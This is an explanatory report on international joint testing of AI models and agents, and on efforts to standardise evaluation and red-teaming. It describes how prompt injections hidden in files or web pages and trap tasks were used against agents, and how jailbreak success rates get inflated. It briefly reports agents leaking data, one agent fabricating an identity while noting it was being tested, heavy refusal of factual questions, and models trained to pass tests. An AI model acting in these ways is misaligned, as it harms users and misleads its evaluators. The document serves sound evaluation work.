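An audit usually covers one company at a time. In a joint test, several evaluators test the same models, which can show how much a result depends on the method. Government institutes have run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

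### Three joint exercises

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, counted three published exercises and found no later one. The US, UK and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and the safety of models in ten languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Singapore ran all the language tests, and each institute then reviewed the responses in its own languages. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, and every member except the US took part.

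*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in detail. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a prompt injection. A third group contained a trap, such as a request to post a set of tweets, one of which included a password. The tools were simulated, so an agent could not do real damage by, for example, sending stolen money.

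People labelled each run as a pass or a fail. Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of the time on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. The published results do not name the models because the institutes were more interested in improving their methods than in the scores.

### What counted as a pass

Agents could fail a task without following an injected instruction, so subtracting Model A's 46% pass rate from 100% would not give its attack success rate. An agent that refused a harmless task failed, even if it also ignored the injected instruction. On tasks with a trap, an agent could fail because it couldn't use its tools. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, so an incompetent agent could score as badly as an unsafe one. Model B was the smaller of the two models,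 and some of its 23-point deficit may reflect incompetence rather than weak safeguards.

Some agents also passed too easily. They sometimes read an injected instruction as ordinary text rather than a command, and the scoring rules counted this as resisting the attack. Seah and colleagues think more realistic injections are needed.

Annotators could mark a run as impossible to assess. Some did so readily, while others chose pass or fail anyway. The published formula divides passes by total tasks. If that total included runs marked impossible to assess, a cautious annotator would have lowered the pass rate for a whole language.

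These problems make small differences between languages hard to interpret. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Translation added more noise. A translator might change a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which would break the tool.

The highest pass rates for agents, on a few combinations of model and task, were about 60% to 70%. The highest in the previous exercise, which used conversations, was about 99%. Seah and colleagues see this as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, but caution that the models, topics and amount of data had also changed.

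### How the institutes' judges compared with people

Two other language models also judged the runs. One disagreed with the human labels on 15% to 36% of runs, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. A judge that disagrees with people on 30% of runs could have the same overall pass rate as they do, if its mistakes cancel out, or one as much as 30 points away. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. An institute that relied on them to compare languages would have made the Mandarin results look worse than they were.

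The disagreement was larger than in the second exercise, and part of the increase may come from a change in procedure. After the second exercise, participants suggested keeping the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet so that they would not influence the annotators. Singapore did this in the third exercise. If annotators had tended to go along with the verdicts they saw, moving the verdicts would have increased the measured disagreement without making the judges worse.

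France found a likely source of error in the judges' instructions. The judges had to identify the type of task before deciding whether the agent had passed. They sometimes got the type wrong, for example by classifying a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Since the institutes already knew which tasks were malicious, France wrote instructions without this step. It also added a question about whether the agent's tools had failed, which would help to separate safe behaviour from incompetence. France tried the new instructions on a model of its own as a proof of concept.

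South Korea varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each setting, and found no significant change in Model A's average pass rate. This matches what Chouldechova and colleagues found for single attempts on Llama 2, but South Korea's averages could not show whether temperature matters when an attacker makes many attempts.

It also compared models of different sizes. Larger models generally passed more often, but in one family the larger model did worse on fraud. The institute could not explain this but suggested, among other possibilities, that the AI judges had mislabelled failures.

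### Running one test in several places

Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests on its own platform, so every language was tested the same way. But this couldn't show whether a second institute following the same written instructions would have obtained the same pass rates. Chemistry laboratories check whether their results agree by separately analysing samples of the same material. AI institutes could do the same with one model snapshot, one set of tasks and one written protocol.

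The cybersecurity tests offered a better opportunity. Three members of the International Network ran them, including the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

Some institutes have continued joint testing in smaller groups. In January 2026, *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reported on a joint test of how agents handle sensitive data during routine work. Agents leaked data even when nobody was trying to make them. Such a test is useful to companies that deploy agents, but it measures accidental leaks and is weak evidence of how well agents resist attackers.

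### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried a different kind of joint test. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models to keep them from interfering with the tests.

OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did less well on its jailbreak tests than its own o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, but that o3 was at least as well aligned as the Claude models overall.

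The companies did not agree on a common test, so each comparison used one company's own tests. A developer has usually had the chance to fix the failures that its own tests reveal, while its rival may not have seen those tests before. OpenAI's finding about jailbreaks is therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic's finding about o3, which was unfavorable to Anthropic, the company that designed the test.

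One of OpenAI's other tests shows how much a ranking can depend on scoring. When asked factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time and made fewer false statements than OpenAI's models, which answered more questions. Which models rank higher depends on how many refusals a user would accept to avoid one false answer.

### What the Network's members agree on

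Network members met in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss how evaluators should work. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they develop or run it.
- They should report their methods and choices so that others can repeat the work.
- They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test to match.
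- They should check for mistakes, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
- They should describe each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should come with estimates of uncertainty, and test conditions should resemble real use.
- Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

These principles would improve many red-team reports, but they leave the hardest choices to the evaluator. One team could measure a jailbreak's best performance while another simulates ordinary users. Both would comply with the third principle, but their results would not be comparable. The teams would at least have to explain the difference.

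NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the agreement preliminary and says it covers automated evaluations. The announcement also commits CAISI to advocating for US interests in the Network. China, whose developers make many of the leading open-weight models, is not a member, so agreement among the ten members doesn't mean Chinese evaluators would test those models the same way.

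The members also left five questions open. They met again in Seoul in July 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes what individual institutes had written about three of the questions.

| Open question | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| Should an evaluation start from a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm? | None listed |
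| What should evaluators prioritise? | France suggests asking which decision the results will inform, and starting with light tests before going deeper |
| What information should they share? | Canada favours openness, except for sensitive details such as jailbreaks and weapons-related data |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |
| How should evaluators test whole systems rather than models? | Singapore recommends realistic environments, and a mixture of rules, AI judges and people to score the results |

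Several of these points matter more for red-teaming than for other tests. A mathematics score can describe the model alone, but a jailbreak usually has to get past filters and account checks as well. Publishing jailbreak prompts can also help people do harm, which isn't a risk with most mathematics questions.

### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, at the time of the Seoul meeting. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do.

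Under the guidance, evaluators should always score different models' outputs with the same criteria and the same judge. They may vary the prompts and settings to find the best each model can do, since a prompt that works badly on one model is weak evidence of that model's ability. If they want to know how one particular prompt performs, they should keep it the same for every model.

Red-teamers face a similar choice between giving every model the same attacks and looking for the best attack on each. The rule about scoring is harder to apply, because a judge's error rates can differ between models. The guidance partly addresses this by recommending that evaluators compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample.

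The Network also recommends that evaluators divide their test items into three separate sets: a handful to explore with, a larger set for tuning the prompts, and a final set used only for the reported result. This would prevent evaluators from reusing the same items across these stages, a common mistake in red-teaming.

Suppose a red team tries 30 jailbreaks on the same 20 requests, and each jailbreak has a true success rate of 20%. By chance, the best of the 30 will typically succeed on about eight requests, or 40%. If the team reports that figure, it will report twice the true rate. Testing the chosen jailbreak on new requests would bring the estimate back to about 20%. CAISI took this precaution in its agent-hijacking test of GLM-5.2.

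Reserving items for the final set makes the result less precise. The guidance suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items as a starting point. A team that reserved a quarter of its 264 requests would have 66 for the final result. A success rate of 10% would then have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, compared with less than four for the full set. The guidance notes that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage, so a team with few requests may need to write more.

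The Network also warns that a model may behave differently when the prompt suggests it is being tested. In the third joint exercise, for example, one agent made up an identity for a government application while describing the task as an exercise. If it had believed the application was real, it might have refused, or it might have complied without comment. Evaluators should report such remarks, but a model may also notice a test without mentioning it.

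### Why red-teaming is harder to standardise

The guidance expressly excludes red-team testing, even where evaluators can automate it. It does call for evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and to describe any jailbreak they used to get past refusals.

Red-teaming is treated separately partly because the test includes an opponent. The result of a jailbreak test depends on the attacker's skill, tools and patience, whereas a science question is equally hard whoever types it. To produce comparable rates, two red teams would need to agree on the requests, the judge, who does the attacking, for how long and with what information. Even then, one team might have an unusually gifted member, as happened in Gray Swan's second competition.

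Developers also have different incentives in red-team tests. In an ordinary test of coding or mathematics, a developer wants the evaluator to get the best performance out of its model, because a high score helps sell it. In a red-team test, a stronger effort by the evaluator makes the model look worse, so if a standard lets evaluators decide how hard to try, the developer has a reason to choose one who will try less hard.

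People also disagree more about what counts as success than about the answer to a mathematics problem. In the third joint exercise, annotators were unsure whether it was acceptable to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and whether unblocking a website was always unsafe. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test. An international standard would have to settle them for countries with different laws, or let each country use its own definition, in which case the rates wouldn't match.

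Preregistration, which means fixing a study's aims and methods before collecting data, could help with some of this. The Network's guidance describes it as best practice in AI evaluation. A red team can commit in advance to its goals, attempt budget, judge and stopping rule, although it can't preregister attacks it hasn't invented yet. Committing to these would prevent the team from choosing them after seeing which choices favour a particular model.

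### Agreement outside the Network

Researchers have also sought agreement across a wider group. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the Evals-Consensus project had published its first guidance, after a public consultation and a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. This process reduces the influence of the most senior or talkative participants.

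The guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. People and organisations from several sectors signed a statement in support. Reuel and colleagues had been using their review of evaluation practices to gather expert opinion for a Delphi study on evaluation standards, probably this one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, David Manheim, head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, discusses failures such as unclear reporting and training models to pass a test.

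People can agree on a general practice but disagree about who enforces it. A developer, an auditor and a regulator could all agree that an evaluator should check that a test is ready before running it. The developer might want to do this privately, while the auditor might want evidence that outsiders can verify. Providing that evidence costs the developer more and exposes more of the test, so a developer who supports the check may not agree to outside verification.

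CAISI's draft on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, was open for public comment in early 2026, and the Network's July document still links to the draft. The draft covers benchmarks in general, so it can help red-teamers with matters such as logging and uncertainty, but it isn't a standard for attacking a model. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have taken up red-teaming more directly in part 7 of their 42119 series on testing AI. Part 8 covers the quality of generative AI systems that respond to text prompts.

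On October 20, 2026, OWASP, a non-profit known for its guidance on software security, released the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* for red-teamers. The manual divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the places where an attacker could get in, exploitation, persistence, assessing the impact, reporting and remediation. It covers models, applications, agents and systems that accept images or sound, and emphasises findings that others can reproduce.

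The phases resemble those of a conventional security test, in which a team breaks into a company's system and helps repair it. Following them should make a team less likely to forget to test an agent's tools or check a fix. However, two teams could follow the same eight phases with different goals and budgets, so using the same manual would not by itself make their success rates comparable.

### The case for standardising now

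Supporters of early standards can point out that every month without them, developers publish more results that nobody can compare. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes growing agreement across countries that current evaluations fall short and that the gap needs closing promptly.

*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that developers could agree on how to run a set of public benchmarks, apply the method to both current and retired models, and sign a joint report of the results. They could do this before any standards body finishes its work. Including retired models would help link old results to new ones. In the longer term, developers could give their private tests to independent organisations, which would run them on other companies' models without revealing the questions. This would suit red-teaming because publishing the attacks would spoil the test.

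The opposing fear is that a standard would keep a weak method in use. If the Network had adopted the judging instructions from its third exercise as a standard, evaluators who followed it would have asked judges to guess which tasks were malicious. The standard would also have led readers to trust the results more than they should.

Whether to standardise depends on the part of the test. It is probably safe to standardise practices that help readers interpret any test, such as recording the model's snapshot and keeping full logs. A particular judge or list of attacks will go out of date much faster, but evaluators can still agree to share one for a limited period if they plan how to replace it.

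The Network's guidance includes a version numbering system for this, borrowed from software. Each test has a number such as 1.0.0. The first digit changes when evaluators alter the design significantly, the second when they make smaller additions or adjustments, and the third when they fix a bug. A reader who saw results from versions 1.2.0 and 2.0.0 would know not to compare them directly.

### Who can test independently

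Shared methods are of limited use if evaluators can't apply them freely. Adan and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one who can choose methods, interpret results and publish findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computing power and model access. The evaluator also needs the means to repeat tests and to keep testing as new models appear.

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to turn such ideas into minimum conditions in a standard called AEF-1. According to Adan and colleagues, it calls for evaluators to have sufficient model access, computing power and time, and to control the scope, methods and how results are presented. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the Forum's founding members, including METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions. Evaluators wrote these conditions and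 would benefit from them, but it is hard to see how a red team could do thorough work without them.

Red-teamers have particular reason to worry about losing access to models, because their work looks like misuse and a developer can close their accounts or withdraw free credits. Adan and colleagues describe a benchmark in African languages whose researchers tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI. There is no sign that the credits affected the results, but the researchers had no assurance that they could repeat the test on the next release.

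*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* goes further, arguing that evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute have ended up helping the companies they set out to check. A company can cite outside testing as evidence of responsibility, whatever the testers found. But the UK institute jailbroke every system it tested, which does not flatter those companies. Neither its trends report nor the third joint exercise named the models, however, so readers could not use the findings to choose between products.

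Some evaluators can be more independent than others. Adan and colleagues examined each member's role in the Network's three exercises and found that the institutes leading the exercises also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Four institutes that weren't leading the third exercise contributed substantially to its design. One of them, Kenya, provided ten new fraud tasks, including ones on phishing and impersonation, but was the only one of the four that did not run any models.

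Money alone doesn't explain this division of work, because there is no record of Canada running models in any of the exercises either. The study relies on published documents, so it can't show whether the two countries wanted a larger role. It also defines independence partly as the ability to run tests, so some link between running models and being independent is inevitable.

The division could still affect the quality of the results. The AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Network has no Indian member. Kenya's annotators were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but Kenya scored its tasks with tools designed elsewhere. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and have the right to publish. Under those terms, Kenya could have rerun the Kiswahili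 tasks with different judging instructions to see how much of the disagreement went away.
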